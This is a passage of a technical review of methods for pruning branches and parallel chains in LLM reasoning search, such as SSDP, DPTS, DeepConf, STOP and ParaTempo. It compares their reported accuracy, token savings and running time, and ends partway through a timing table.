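Two branches that express the same idea in different words waste compute even if both are correct. *Chopping Trees* (2025) introduces SSDP, which merges such branches during the search. After the generator has written the children of a node, a small separate model converts each child's text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program groups children whose lists have a cosine similarity above 0.75, keeps the one in each group that a reward model scores highest, and discards the others.

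The experiments compared SSDP with DPTS, the parallel tree search it builds on, using four small Qwen and Llama models on GSM8K and MATH500. SSDP was about 2.3 times as fast overall, with individual results between 2.0 and 2.8. The paper also reports exploring 85% to 90% fewer nodes. However, in its detailed counts, which cover only the smallest model, that figure matches the drop in nodes generated, while nodes explored fell by 75% to 78%.

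| Qwen2.5 1.5B on MATH500, per problem | DPTS | SSDP | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes generated | 214.4 | 31.1 | 85% |
| Nodes explored | 53.3 | 11.5 | 78% |
| Time | 37.4 s | 19.0 s | 49% |

Time fell much less than the number of nodes because the time per generated node rose about 3.5-fold, from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds. DPTS generates many nodes in parallel, so removing some from a batch may barely shorten the time that batch takes. A ten-step solution still needs ten generations in a row, however many branches are pruned. SSDP must also compare the children before it can continue. Node counts are therefore a poor measure of waiting time, although they may be closer to the amount of computation.

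In *Chopping Trees*, SSDP scored lower than DPTS in all eight comparisons, by 0.4 to 5.4 percentage points and averaging 2.0, although the paper reports no systematic loss of accuracy. Eight losses out of eight would be very unlikely if merging had no effect. The paper's larger speedups, of five to eight times over best-of-N, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search, are less reliable because the timings for those methods come from the earlier DPTS paper rather than new measurements.

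Merging is safe only when similar text means equivalent reasoning. The lines "3 × 17 = 41" and "3 × 17 = 51" look almost the same, but only the second is right. If the program groups them, the reward model has to pick the right one. The paper acknowledges this risk and that it did not fully measure how often merging removes a different and useful line of reasoning.

### Dropping low scores

*Dynamic Parallel Tree Search for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes DPTS, which prunes by confidence. It divides the paths that run in parallel into two groups. *Exploitation* paths continue from one step to the next, while the program chooses *exploration* paths afresh each time from a pool of candidates. The program stops an exploitation path if its best child has a confidence below a threshold, and an exploration node with high enough confidence can join the exploitation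 group. A stopped path can in principle return later, so this pruning is milder than permanent deletion.

The threshold is a fraction λ of the average confidence of the nodes expanded so far. Once five paths have finished, the program compares each new node's confidence with the highest confidence instead of the average.

Ding and colleagues justify the rule with a measurement on Math500, where only 6.2% of paths with below-average confidence were the first to reach the best-scoring solution. This evidence is weaker than it seems because a low figure is normal for any path. If a search finishes ten paths, a randomly chosen one has a 10% chance of being first to reach the best solution. The best-scoring solution may also be incorrect, since it was simply the one a reward model rated highest.

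DPTS was two to four times as fast as Monte Carlo tree search on mathematics problems, with similar or better accuracy in most cases. With Qwen2.5 7B on Math500, DPTS took 54 seconds per problem and reached 76.2% accuracy, compared with 121 seconds and 75.2% for Monte Carlo tree search and 91 seconds and 71.6% for Best-of-N. On easy programming problems, DPTS took 127 seconds and produced at least one passing program for 41.5% of problems, compared with 230 seconds and 43.7% for Monte Carlo tree search.

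Running paths in parallel accounts for only some of the speedup. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, parallel generation alone reduced the time from 117 to 108 seconds. Dividing the paths into two groups reduced it to 77 seconds, and adding the rules for stopping and promoting paths reduced it to 45, while accuracy rose from 58.2% to 59.2%. A version with only the stopping rule and no exploration paths took 32 seconds, but its accuracy was 57.0%.

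In the threshold tests, accuracy fell when the program stopped too many paths. At λ = 0.9, the stopping rule affected 15.6% of transitions and accuracy was 58.6%. At λ = 1.0, it affected 41.4% and accuracy fell to 53.0%, below that of ordinary Monte Carlo tree search. At λ = 0.4, the rule stopped no paths, yet the search took only 38 seconds, less than at any higher setting. Stopping more paths therefore cannot by itself explain the time savings.

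Another possible score for a partial solution is *pointwise mutual information*. For a question x and a partial solution s, it is

log p(s | x) − log p(s)

The first term is the log-probability of the text given the question, and the second is its log-probability without the question. A stock phrase such as "let us consider this carefully" is about equally likely in both cases, so it scores near zero. A step with a probability of 0.2 given the question and 0.001 without it scores ln 200 ≈ 5.3. The score corrects for fluent but empty text and needs no trial completions. A high score doesn't guarantee correctness, because a wrong calculation with the question's own numbers can also score highly.

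A predictor trained on correct and incorrect solutions addresses correctness more directly. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Specialized Tree of Thought through Plug-and-Play Predictors*, train one called DST as follows:

1. The model generates full trees for 20 to 200 problems of one kind.
2. A checker labels each final answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each earlier node receives the average score of its children, multiplied by 0.99 to favour short solutions. A node with two right answers and one wrong one below it scores 0.66.
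4. A small decision-tree model learns to predict these scores from the language model's hidden states and from how closely each step matches the earlier ones.

The generator first writes one next thought. If its predicted score is at least 0.7 (0.8 on the logic tasks), the program accepts it and generates no alternatives. Otherwise the program generates more thoughts and prunes by score, keeping up to three nodes per level. In the paper's text, low-scoring thoughts stay in the ranking, but in its pseudocode the program drops them all and can end without an answer.

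The table shows accuracy and average tokens per problem with Qwen3-8B. GPQA contains difficult science questions, and BoardgameQA tests reasoning from contradictory information.

| Problems | Single chain | Full tree | DPTS | DST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.1%, 800 | 92.8%, 3,975 | 90.6%, 3,470 | 92.4%, 992 |
| MATH-500 | 92.1%, 2,680 | 94.2%, 6,168 | 94.6%, 5,379 | 94.2%, 3,442 |
| GPQA | 44.8%, 4,089 | 48.6%, 12,964 | 48.1%, 11,090 | 49.7%, 8,230 |
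| BoardgameQA | 34.0%, 4,425 | 42.0%, 18,645 | 42.0%, 14,378 | 46.0%, 8,985 |

Gao and colleagues report that DST used 26% to 75% fewer tokens than the full tree across all models and tasks. DPTS saved only 13% to 23% in the table, so its two- to fourfold speedups over Monte Carlo tree search probably come from better scheduling and a slower baseline as well as from generating less text.

DST needs a good predictor. Without the hidden states, DST's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 85.7%, below that of a single chain. A predictor trained on GSM8K worked almost as well on MATH-500 as one trained on that dataset, but the transfer tests covered only mathematics. The token counts exclude the tokens used to generate the predictor's training trees.

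Some of the accuracy figures are hard to reconcile. Gao and colleagues report 93.6% on MATH-500 for a single chain from Llama 3.1 8B, while *Chopping Trees* reports 60.2% for SSDP and 61.9% for DPTS with the same model. Pruning cannot explain a gap of more than 30 points, so comparisons within each paper are more trustworthy than comparisons between papers.

### Calibrated deletion

The thresholds in these methods come from trial and error, and none of them limits how often the program loses its last good branch. Qian and colleagues designed PAC-CF to do so. Their theorem about biased evaluators shows why deletion needs a margin, but the practical rule finds the margin from past searches, without knowing the bias:

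1. Run the ordinary search on held-out tasks, without PAC-CF. At each node, record all the candidate next steps and the average of four evaluator scores for each.
2. After the search, use a checker to mark the candidates that lead to a correct solution.
3. Wherever there is a marked candidate, subtract the best marked candidate's score from the highest score. In the Game of 24 example with scores of 82, 80 and 76, only the last candidate can reach 24, so the gap is 6. If the leader is itself marked, the gap is 0.
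4. Keep the largest gap from each task, because one false prune is enough to lose the solution.
5. Collect 60 such gaps, sort them from smallest to largest, and take the 58th as the threshold. This is the 95% quantile with a small correction for the sample size.
6. In later searches, delete only candidates that score below the leader by more than the threshold.

The guarantee follows from a ranking argument. If a new task comes from the same source as the 60 calibration tasks, its largest gap is equally likely to take any of the 61 places when all the gaps are ranked from smallest to largest. The probability that it is no larger than the 58th-smallest calibration gap is therefore at least 58/61, or 95.1%. In that case, at least one good candidate survives at every node where the ordinary search had one.

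However, this guarantee applies only to the path the ordinary search takes. Once PAC-CF deletes a candidate, the search may go elsewhere and meet nodes unlike those in the calibration runs. The guarantee also excludes tasks on which the ordinary search never had a good candidate. A new evaluator, search program or kind of task requires a new calibration. Even if a good branch survives pruning, the search may run out of budget before using it. The 95% is an average over tasks, so the failures could be concentrated among the hardest ones.

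Qian and colleagues tested the rule on the Game of 24, Blocksworld and GTA, a set of tasks in which a model must plan how to use software tools. They added it to five search programs, including Monte Carlo tree search, Levin tree search and ToolTree, which already prunes by rank. They capped each search at 100, 200, 300 or 500 model requests per task.

PAC-CF made 6% to 9% fewer requests and used 7% to 10% fewer tokens, averaged over the task sets and search programs. The table shows the change in performance, measured by success rate on the two puzzles and by a score for correct tool plans on GTA.

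| Request limit | Average change in performance (95% interval) | Change on the Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +1.1 points (0.3 to 1.9) | −1.0 |
| 200 | +0.8 points (0.0 to 1.6) | −1.0 |
| 300 | +0.4 points (−0.4 to 1.2) | −1.6 |
| 500 | +0.2 points (−0.6 to 1.0) | −1.8 |

The average gains are clear only at the two lowest limits, where freed requests are most valuable. The losses on the Game of 24 are clear at the two highest. ToolTree also accounts for much of the average gain. It gained 4.4 points when PAC-CF replaced its rank-based pruning, and it used about 24% fewer tokens on tasks that finished within the limit. Without ToolTree, the average change in performance is +0.3 points at the lowest limit and −0.9 at the highest.

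The rule rarely removed every good candidate at a node. With up to 100 requests, 97.5% of the Game of 24 searches that encountered a good candidate kept at least one at every node they examined, as did 99.8% of the Blocksworld searches. This does not show that the evaluator was accurate. When Qian and colleagues applied the thresholds to recorded Game of 24 searches, the rule removed 4.6% of all candidates in Levin tree search but 7.3% of the good ones. In ToolChain*, another of the five programs, it removed 12.9% of all candidates and 12.3% of the good ones. The rule was apparently safe in these two programs because it removed few candidates and the puzzles often had several good continuations.

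The required margins were wide. On the evaluator's scale from 0 to 100, the Game of 24 thresholds ranged from 20 to 50 points, and with a different evaluator, Ministral-3-14B, from 45 to 85. A few badly misjudged tasks can determine the threshold. For ToolChain* on Blocksworld, the 95% quantile gave a threshold of 90 points and the 90% quantile gave 15, though the two quantiles are only three places apart in a list of 60.

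A lower threshold saved many more tokens, but its effect on the score varied by task. On Blocksworld, with Ministral-3-14B and a limit of 500 requests, the 95% rule saved almost no tokens and lost 0.4 points, while the 90% rule saved 23% but lost 7.8 points. On the Game of 24, the 90% rule saved 17% and gained 0.4 points.

### Why the savings range from 10% to over 75%

Pruning saves the most on problems that barely need a tree. A single chain from Qwen3-32B solved 96% of Li's GSM8K problems, and the full tree solved only two more out of 100. DST saved 75% of tokens on GSM8K but only 37% on GPQA. On Blocksworld, where the tree more than doubled the number of problems solved, Li's direct-prompt test saved only 21%. PAC-CF's puzzles also require real choices between branches, which helps explain its smaller savings.

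Little search remained in the cases where Li found the largest savings. With the direct-prompt test, Tree of Thoughts averaged 1.6 generator calls per GSM8K problem, down from 7.4, and 2.5 per Math500 problem, down from 12.7. Branching even once takes several calls, so most of these problems probably involved none. Accuracy on Math500 was still 7 points above the single chain's, which suggests that much of the tree's advantage came from its step-by-step prompt. Li's comparison would be more informative if it included a single chain with the same prompt.

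A wasteful baseline can also make a pruning method look better. In the DPTS tests, Monte Carlo tree search had no rule for stopping early and often ran until it reached the time or memory limit. With this search, Qwen2.5 72B scored 67.0% under a 250-second limit, while the 14B model scored 76.0% under a 150-second limit. The larger model had evidently run out of time. DPTS raised the 72B model's score to 74.7%, a real benefit under that limit, but it would have had a smaller advantage over a better-tuned search.

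The methods also act at different points. Li's direct-prompt test and DST can accept a step before the model has written any alternatives, so they avoid generating those alternatives and their descendants. PAC-CF deletes a candidate only after the model has generated it and the evaluator has scored it four times, so it can save only later work. The search then uses the freed requests on other branches, which offsets some of the saving. On the Game of 24, adding PAC-CF to ToolTree cut token use by about half but produced a tree with roughly 20% more nodes.

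PAC-CF has the most direct evidence on false prunes, because Qian and colleagues checked whether a good branch survived at each node. The other trials rely mainly on final accuracy, which can hide false prunes on problems that the unpruned search would have failed anyway. Small samples add to the uncertainty, since a drop of two or three points on 100 problems could easily be due to chance. The reported savings of 75% or more are good evidence that ordinary trees branch too often on easy problems. Deleting low-scoring branches on problems that need a search would more realistically save about 10% with current evaluators, and perhaps a quarter in favourable cases such as ToolTree.

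## Trials of pruning among parallel chains

Stopping one of several parallel chains is the same decision as pruning a node in a tree, because both abandon a partial solution based on a signal. The trials with parallel chains use recent reasoning models, which few of the tree experiments do. They are also an easier test of pruning. Parallel chains share no nodes, so stopping one loses only that chain, whereas pruning a tree node removes everything that could have grown from it. And when a vote over dozens of chains decides the answer, losing a few correct chains rarely matters. The program cannot return to an earlier point in a chain and continue differently, though the model may backtrack within the chain.

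### DeepConf

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, introduced DeepConf, which stops a chain when the model becomes unsure of its next tokens. If P(1), …, P(k) are the probabilities of the k most likely next tokens, the confidence at that point is

C = −(1/k) Σ ln P(j)

C is high when the model assigns most of the probability to one token, because the alternatives then have tiny probabilities. With k = 3, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give C = 3.08, while 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give C = 1.42. The program averages C over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens, so one unusual word has little effect, but a long passage of uncertain predictions lowers the score. An average over the whole chain can hide such a passage.

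For each question, the method works as follows:

1. Generate 16 complete chains and record the lowest window confidence in each.
2. Set a threshold from these values. The aggressive version sets it so that only the top 10% of the 16 chains would pass, and the cautious version so that 90% would.
3. Generate more chains, stopping each one as soon as its window confidence falls below the threshold.
4. Let the completed chains vote, weighted by confidence. Stop generating when one answer has at least 95% of the weight or when the program has started 512 chains.

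The table shows averages over four mathematics competitions. Token savings are relative to a plain vote over 512 complete chains. DeepSeek-8B is a Qwen3-8B model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Plain vote | Aggressive version | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 83.0% | 87.5%, 70% saved | 82.9%, 41% saved |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.4% | 81.7%, 55% saved | 80.9%, 36% saved |
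| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.6% | 92.6%, 78% saved | 92.7%, 44% saved |

Much of the saving comes from the 95% rule, which ends sampling early, rather than from pruning. For Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME, the cautious version saved 56% of tokens, but only 3% when the program always ran through all 512 chains. The aggressive version saved 67% and 30%, respectively.

The aggressive version also stops chains fairly late. If it stops nine in ten of the chains after the first 16, and those chains would have been of average length, a 30% saving means it stops them about two-thirds of the way through. For DeepSeek-8B, where pruning alone saved 57%, it would stop them about a third of the way through on average.

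Confidence near the start of a chain did not improve the vote. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues finished all 512 chains and let only the most confident 10% vote. Averaged over 23 combinations of model and problem set, accuracy was 84.6% when they measured confidence over the last tenth of each chain, 81.9% when they measured it over the first tenth, and 83.0% with the plain vote. They explain that the opening of a chain mostly restates the problem and plans an approach.

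The paper's headline accuracy of 99.9% on the 2025 AIME also comes from a test that ran all 512 chains to the end, so it saved no computation. With pruning during generation, the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 97.9%, compared with 97.1% for the plain vote. Selecting by confidence can also reduce accuracy when a model's wrong answers have high confidence. On one competition, keeping the chains with the highest average confidence lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 92.9% to 80.3%.

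### DeepConf with fewer chains

Other researchers have obtained weaker results from DeepConf, mostly with far fewer chains. Zhang and colleagues used it as a baseline for their own method, ParaTempo, with 16 chains per question and at most 16,384 tokens per chain. Across three mathematics competitions and GPQA Diamond, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averaged 61.4% with DeepConf's cautious version and 58.2% with the aggressive one. It averaged 72.2% with a plain vote over 16 chains and 65.3% with a single chain. With GPT-OSS-20B, both versions of DeepConf used about 30% more tokens than the plain vote and were less accurate.

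The small number of chains is the most likely cause. DeepConf normally finishes 16 chains to set its threshold, so with only 16 it would have none left to prune unless it set the threshold from fewer. Keeping the top 10% of 16 would also leave only one or two chains to vote. The token limit may have contributed, since chains in Fu's tests averaged 13,000 to 29,000 tokens, depending on the model and competition. But the same limit applied to the plain vote, which did much better.

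*Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepConf with 32 chains and longer limits, and DeepConf did reasonably well. Across three models and three problem sets, it was on average 2.4 points more accurate than a plain vote over 32 chains. However, more than half of that average comes from a single gain of 13.7 points, and the two methods ran on different software. Token savings ranged from slightly below zero to 45%.

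More chains do not guarantee a benefit, however. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, DeepConf's scores barely changed the outcome of a vote over 128 finished chains, except when the vote included only the top 10%. That filter worked less well than in Fu's tests, which the paper attributes to the smaller number of voters (about 13 of 128 chains, compared with about 51 of 512).

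### Four kinds of signal against random pruning

The best test of a pruning signal is whether it beats stopping chains at random. In April 2026, Bi and colleagues made this comparison for four kinds of signal, which they classify by whether the signal comes from inside the model and whether it is trained:

- **Text similarity** (outside, untrained). The program removes chains that use much the same words as others.
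- **An outside judge** (outside, trained). A separate process reward model scores each chain's text.
- **Raw confidence** (inside, untrained). The program calculates perplexity and entropy from the model's token probabilities.
- **A trained predictor** (inside, trained). This is their own method, STOP.

STOP appends a few special tokens to an unfinished chain. An adapter, which is a small set of added weights, is active only while the model processes those tokens, and a classifier uses the result to estimate the chain's chance of success. The original weights stay fixed, so the model writes its chains exactly as before.

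For every question, the model started 64 chains and paused them after 2,048 tokens. The program kept the eight with the highest scores, and the model finished those. Random pruning would, on average, not change the share of correct chains, so the baseline is the accuracy of all 64 chains when finished. The table shows how many percentage points the accuracy of the eight kept chains was above or below that baseline, averaged over four mathematics competitions. The first three models are versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters.

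| Signal | 1.5B | 7B | 8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Random pruning (accuracy)* | *24.7%* | *42.3%* | *68.4%* | *65.6%* |
| Text similarity | −0.8 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| Outside judge | +1.1 | −0.2 | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| Raw confidence | +1.6 | +1.2 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| STOP | +4.3 | +4.7 | +2.9 | +3.4 |

Raw confidence helped the two weakest models slightly and the two strongest hardly at all. On the 2024 AIME, for example, GPT-OSS-20B's surviving chains were right 75.0% of the time with raw confidence, 75.3% with random pruning and 77.5% with STOP. There were only 240 survivors across the exam's 30 problems, so STOP's lead over random pruning was only five or six chains. STOP also beat random pruning in all 20 combinations of model and problem set, which is stronger evidence. Text similarity is at a disadvantage in this test because it is meant to remove duplicates, which may be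 right or wrong.

The results were better on GPQA Diamond's science questions, where STOP raised accuracy by 6 to 15 points and raw confidence raised it by up to 3. GPT-OSS-20B's chains averaged only about 4,300 tokens on these questions, so the check came almost halfway through. STOP may also have benefited from training on the other questions in GPQA.

### What the token savings reveal

These experiments also allow a check of the cost formula for parallel chains, f + g(1 − f) + c, where f is the fraction of the chain written before the check, g is the share of chains kept and c is the cost of checking. On the 2024 AIME, the 1.5B model's chains averaged about 12,200 tokens, so f = 2,048/12,200 ≈ 0.168. Keeping 8 of 64 chains gives g = 0.125. Without the cost of checking, the formula predicts

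0.168 + 0.125 × 0.832 ≈ 0.272

or a saving of about 73%. The actual savings were 72.1% with text similarity, 73.1% with raw confidence and 73.9% with STOP, although the survivors' accuracy ranged from 26.3% to 37.9%. The outside judge saved only 58.3%, probably because the count includes the tokens it had to read. Reading 2,048 tokens from every chain makes c about 0.168, which lowers the prediction to 56%.

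STOP may have saved slightly more than predicted because the chains it kept were shorter than average, as correct chains often are. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026), which trains a similar predictor to score chains at the end of each step, gives the example of an AIME problem on which correct chains averaged 35,300 tokens and wrong ones 42,500.

In the 1.5B example, STOP used about as many tokens as 17 complete chains. If 30.1% of those chains were right, about five would be correct, compared with about three of STOP's eight survivors. Finishing 17 chains might therefore be better for a user who can check answers, though STOP's higher share of correct chains may matter more in a vote.

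Bi and colleagues tested voting at equal token budgets, keeping half of the chains instead of an eighth. STOP beat the unpruned vote on nearly all tasks. On the 2025 AIME, it raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 84% to almost 90%. Pruning by raw confidence had inconsistent effects. With the 1.5B model, it raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME but lowered it on the 2025 AIME.

The researchers also fitted a formula for the best share of chains to keep. This share is smaller when the total budget is larger or the check comes later. For chains of about 8,650 tokens, with a check at 2,048 tokens and a budget of 158,000 tokens, the formula gives about 10%. For chains of 12,000 tokens, with a check at 3,000 and a budget of 275,000, it gives about 30%. The data come from the 1.5B model on two problem sets, so other models may need different settings.

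### The price of a trained predictor

STOP needs separate training data for each reasoning model, and labelling it requires completing every unfinished chain 32 times. Depending on the model, the training set contained 10,250 to 23,264 unfinished chains, and labelling them took 38 to 76 hours on eight H100 processors. Judging by typical chain lengths, the 1.5B model generated six or seven billion tokens for this, about as many as pruning 64 chains to eight saves over 11,000 questions. The team plans to release the trained predictors, so users of the four models in the study would not have to produce this data themselves.

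Without the adapter, a plain linear classifier on the 1.5B model's hidden states did little better than random pruning. On the 2024 AIME, the chains it kept were right 31.7% of the time, against 30.1% for random pruning and 36.7% for the full method in the same test. Simple probes did much better in the earlier experiments on intermediate answers, but those probes judged a chain just after it had reached an answer, and many chains have not reached one after 2,048 tokens.

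STOP's accuracy also depends on the number of special tokens. With one token, it was no better than random pruning on the 2024 AIME. It did best with four to six, and accuracy fell with more.

Bi and colleagues retrained the outside judge on the same labels to find out whether the training data alone explained STOP's success. In the mathematics competitions, the judge's average advantage over random pruning rose to 3.0 points for the 1.5B model, fairly close to STOP's 4.3, but was only 1.1 points for the 7B model and 1.2 for the 8B model. For GPT-OSS-20B, the judge remained 0.6 points worse than random pruning. Access to the hidden states therefore seems to matter for the stronger models.

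There is some evidence that the predictor works beyond its training subjects. On 500 logic puzzles, it raised the 7B model's average accuracy from 73.7% to 77.2%. In AIMO3, a mathematics competition for AI systems, the team added it to GPT-OSS-120B, which was equipped with software tools. The score rose from 39 to 42 out of 50 when the program cut 24 chains to eight, and to 43 when it cut 16 to eight. Apart from this small test, the experiments used models of up to 20 billion parameters, no more than a few hundred chains, and a single check at a fixed position.

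### Pruning by early answers

ParaTempo needs no training. It averages a chain's early-answer probabilities over the last seven checks, which are 500 tokens apart, so its confidence is high if the chain has kept favouring one answer. The program can then do four things:

- **Prune.** It stops a chain whose confidence is below the median recorded over the first 15 checks.
- **Retire.** If a chain's leading answer keeps an average probability of at least 90% for nine checks in a row, the program stops the chain but counts its vote.
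- **Fork.** When pruning frees a place, the program copies the most confident chain and continues the copy with different random choices.
- **Finish.** It ends the search when the weighted vote for one answer reaches half of the maximum possible.

Forking gives the copied chains a shared beginning, so the parallel chains become a small tree.

*Parallel-Probe* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also uses early answers, but compares them across chains. It prunes a chain that has disagreed with the majority at several checks in a row, and ends the search when the majority answer has stayed the same for long enough. The table shows the results of Zhang and colleagues' tests with 16 chains, averaged over their four problem sets.

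| Method | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Single chain | 65.3%, 12,000 tokens | 59.9%, 7,000 tokens |
| Plain vote | 72.2%, 225,000 tokens | 71.8%, 125,000 tokens |
| Parallel-Probe | 67.2%, 160,000 tokens | 64.2%, 88,000 tokens |
| ParaTempo | 71.1%, 157,000 tokens | 68.0%, 102,000 tokens |

On the Qwen model, ParaTempo used 30% fewer tokens than the plain vote and lost about one point. On GPT-OSS-20B, it saved only 18% and lost almost four points. Chain length partly explains the difference in savings. ParaTempo intervenes only after 15 checks, or 7,500 tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B's average single chain was shorter than that on two of the four problem sets.

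Most of ParaTempo's token savings came from rules other than pruning. On one set of 30 competition problems, with the Qwen model, the plain vote used 236,800 tokens, ParaTempo used 166,600, and a version of ParaTempo without pruning used 179,100. Accuracy was 73.3% with pruning and 71.7% without it, a difference of two correct answers in 120. Removing retirement lowered accuracy more, to 66.7%. Removing forking lowered accuracy to 70.0% but also reduced token use to 145,500.

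Parallel-Probe did better in its developers' tests, which used 64 chains and four Qwen3 models. It used 22% to 26% fewer tokens and changed average accuracy by −1.9 to +0.5 points. Pruning was again only part of the method. With the smallest model, switching pruning off raised token use by about 15% and left accuracy about the same. Removing the initial waiting period lowered accuracy from 25.8% to 23.5%, because early majorities are unstable.

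Pruning by disagreement is fairly safe when a majority vote decides the answer, since it mostly removes chains that would have been outvoted. It is riskier when a program can check finished answers, because a single correct chain is then enough and pruning may remove it.

The same tests included adaptive self-consistency, an older method that generates one chain at a time and stops when the vote is clear. With Qwen3-8B, it used 64% fewer tokens than 64 chains and kept the same accuracy of 68.6%, while Parallel-Probe saved 25%. Not starting a chain saves more tokens than stopping it partway, but the user waits longer because the chains run one after another.

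### Pruning to one chain and branching late

The most drastic approach is to keep only one chain. In KAPPA, which Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Chain-of-Thought Pruning with Latent Informativeness Signals*, introduced, the model starts 5, 10 or 20 chains and writes until no two are the same. The program then removes the lowest-scoring chains at regular intervals until one is left. Most of the score comes from the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

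D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v))

which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities p differ from q, the probabilities it gives when it has not seen the question. KAPPA tracks how this number changes as the chain grows and adds smaller terms for confidence and entropy.

With a 1.5B version of DeepSeek-R1 and 20 chains, KAPPA used about 2,100 tokens per problem on MATH500, compared with 20,100 for best-of-N. KAPPA was also more accurate, at 27.0% against 25.2%. But a single chain in which the model always took its most probable token scored 29.8% with about 900 tokens. Best-of-N was a weak baseline because it chose the chain with the lowest perplexity. The tests also stopped every chain at 1,024 tokens, and this model often needed more.

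With the stronger Qwen2.5 7B, the gains over best-of-N were less consistent. Li and colleagues suspect that KAPPA prunes good chains too early with this model, and they propose waiting longer before pruning. They did not compare the score with random pruning, which would return one ordinary chain.

Fork-Think avoids the need to prune by building a tree that branches only once, after a shared opening. The model writes this opening, of up to 2,048 tokens, by always choosing its most probable next token. The program then finds the point in the opening where the model is supposedly least confident. The model writes 32 continuations from that point, and the program takes a vote among their answers.

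Across three models and three problem sets, Fork-Think used 3% to 30% fewer tokens than 32 independent chains. Accuracy was 0.4 points higher on average, with changes ranging from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 4.0. The shared opening explains only part of the 30% saving. The independent chains in that case averaged about 21,000 tokens, so sharing an opening of up to 2,048 tokens could save at most about 10%, and the continuations must also have been shorter.

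The choice of branching point probably matters little. Al-Khalili and colleagues' printed formula averages the log-probabilities of the ten most likely tokens and selects the point with the lowest average. It lacks the minus sign in DeepConf's formula, so it would favour points where the model gives one token nearly all the probability. With three tokens, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 average −3.08, lower than the −1.42 for 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The program may work differently, but on the 2024 AIME with DeepSeek-8B, accuracy was 86.0% whether it chose the point with the lowest average, the highest average or the greatest entropy. Independent chains also scored 86.0%.

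The team found that later branching points often led to better answers. However, each question had only one branching point, so this finding compares different questions, and those with later points may have been easier. Sharing an opening is also risky, because a mistake in it affects all 32 continuations.

### Where a signal beats random pruning

Fu's team did not test random pruning, but its results from finished chains allow a rough comparison. A vote over 51 random chains should do about as well as a vote over all 512, or slightly worse, so a clear gain over the full vote means the signal was better than chance. When the program kept the 10% of chains with the highest minimum window confidence, DeepSeek-8B gained 4.1 points on average, Qwen3-8B 1.6 and Qwen3-32B 1.2, while GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B lost 0.1 to 0.2 points.

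The GPT-OSS models had less room to improve because their plain votes were already 87% to 97% accurate. But pruning by raw confidence also did no better than random pruning for GPT-OSS-20B in Bi and colleagues' mathematics tests, where only about two-thirds of its chains were right. How well raw confidence works therefore seems to depend on the model. It also works better late in a chain than after 2,048 tokens.

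A trained predictor is the only signal that consistently beat random pruning early on. It did so on models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters after 2,048 tokens, or 8% to 47% of the average chain. Early answers may also be better than chance, but ParaTempo and Parallel-Probe prune only after several thousand tokens, and neither was compared with random pruning. Pruning a tree after each short step requires judging branches on much less text than any of these methods used.

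## Running time, memory and access to signals in practice

Most trials of pruning count tokens rather than measure running time, but a method that generates fewer tokens can still take longer. When Zhang and colleagues compared ParaTempo with other methods, the cautious version of DeepConf generated less than half as many tokens as a plain vote but took 80% longer. This can happen because of how servers run language models.

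### How a server generates many branches at once

*Vesta* (2026) describes the two phases in which a server handles each request. The server first processes the whole prompt in one pass (*prefill*), then generates the answer one token at a time (*decoding*). In both phases, it stores numbers called keys and values for each token, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. Without this store, the *key-value cache*, the model would have to process the entire text again for every new token.

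The server can reuse the cache for another request that begins with the same text. This suits trees, because their branches share an opening. *RKSC* (2026) notes that standard servers do this only when the shared opening matches character for character. If an evaluator's prompt begins with its own instructions, it cannot use the cache from the generator's prompt, even when both prompts contain the same partial solution.

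Decoding is usually limited by memory traffic, not arithmetic. For every new token, the processor must read all of the model's weights and the cache. *Batching* spreads this cost, because one reading of the weights produces a new token for every branch in the batch. If the branches share no cache, one decoding step takes roughly

(W + B · L · m) / R

where W is the size of the weights, B the number of branches, L their average length in tokens, m the cache per token, and R the speed at which the processor reads memory. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DeFT*, put the cache for about 40,000 tokens of the model Llama 2 7B at 20 GB, so m is about 0.5 MB. The weights take about 14 GB. With branches of 2,000 tokens and a memory speed of 2,000 GB per second, a step takes about 7.5 milliseconds for one branch, 11 for eight and 15 for sixteen. Sixteen branches therefore produce sixteen times as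 much text in twice the time. If the program prunes eight of them, it halves the tokens from then on but shortens each step by only 27%.

Zhang and colleagues' timings fit this pattern. On the 2026 AIME, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B took 92 seconds per problem for one chain and 251 seconds for 16 chains, although the 16 contained 18 times as many tokens. A batch also finishes only when its longest chain does, so stopping the others early may barely shorten the wait.

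### Chains that wait for each other

The table shows tokens and time per problem on the 2026 AIME, measured on a single A100 GPU. All methods used up to 16 chains. The early-stopping vote generates chains in successive groups and stops once the answers agree.

| Method | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 230,000 tokens, 251 s | 119,000 tokens, 111 s |
| Early-stopping vote | 105,000 tokens, 280 s | 102,000 tokens, 143 s |
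| DeepConf, cautious | 101,000 tokens, 451 s | 155,000 tokens, 480 s |
| DeepConf, aggressive | 103,000 tokens, 190 s | 171,000 tokens, 246 s |
| Parallel-Probe | 164,000 tokens, 223 s | 85,000 tokens, 77 s |
| ParaTempo | 162,000 tokens, 198 s | 96,000 tokens, 79 s |

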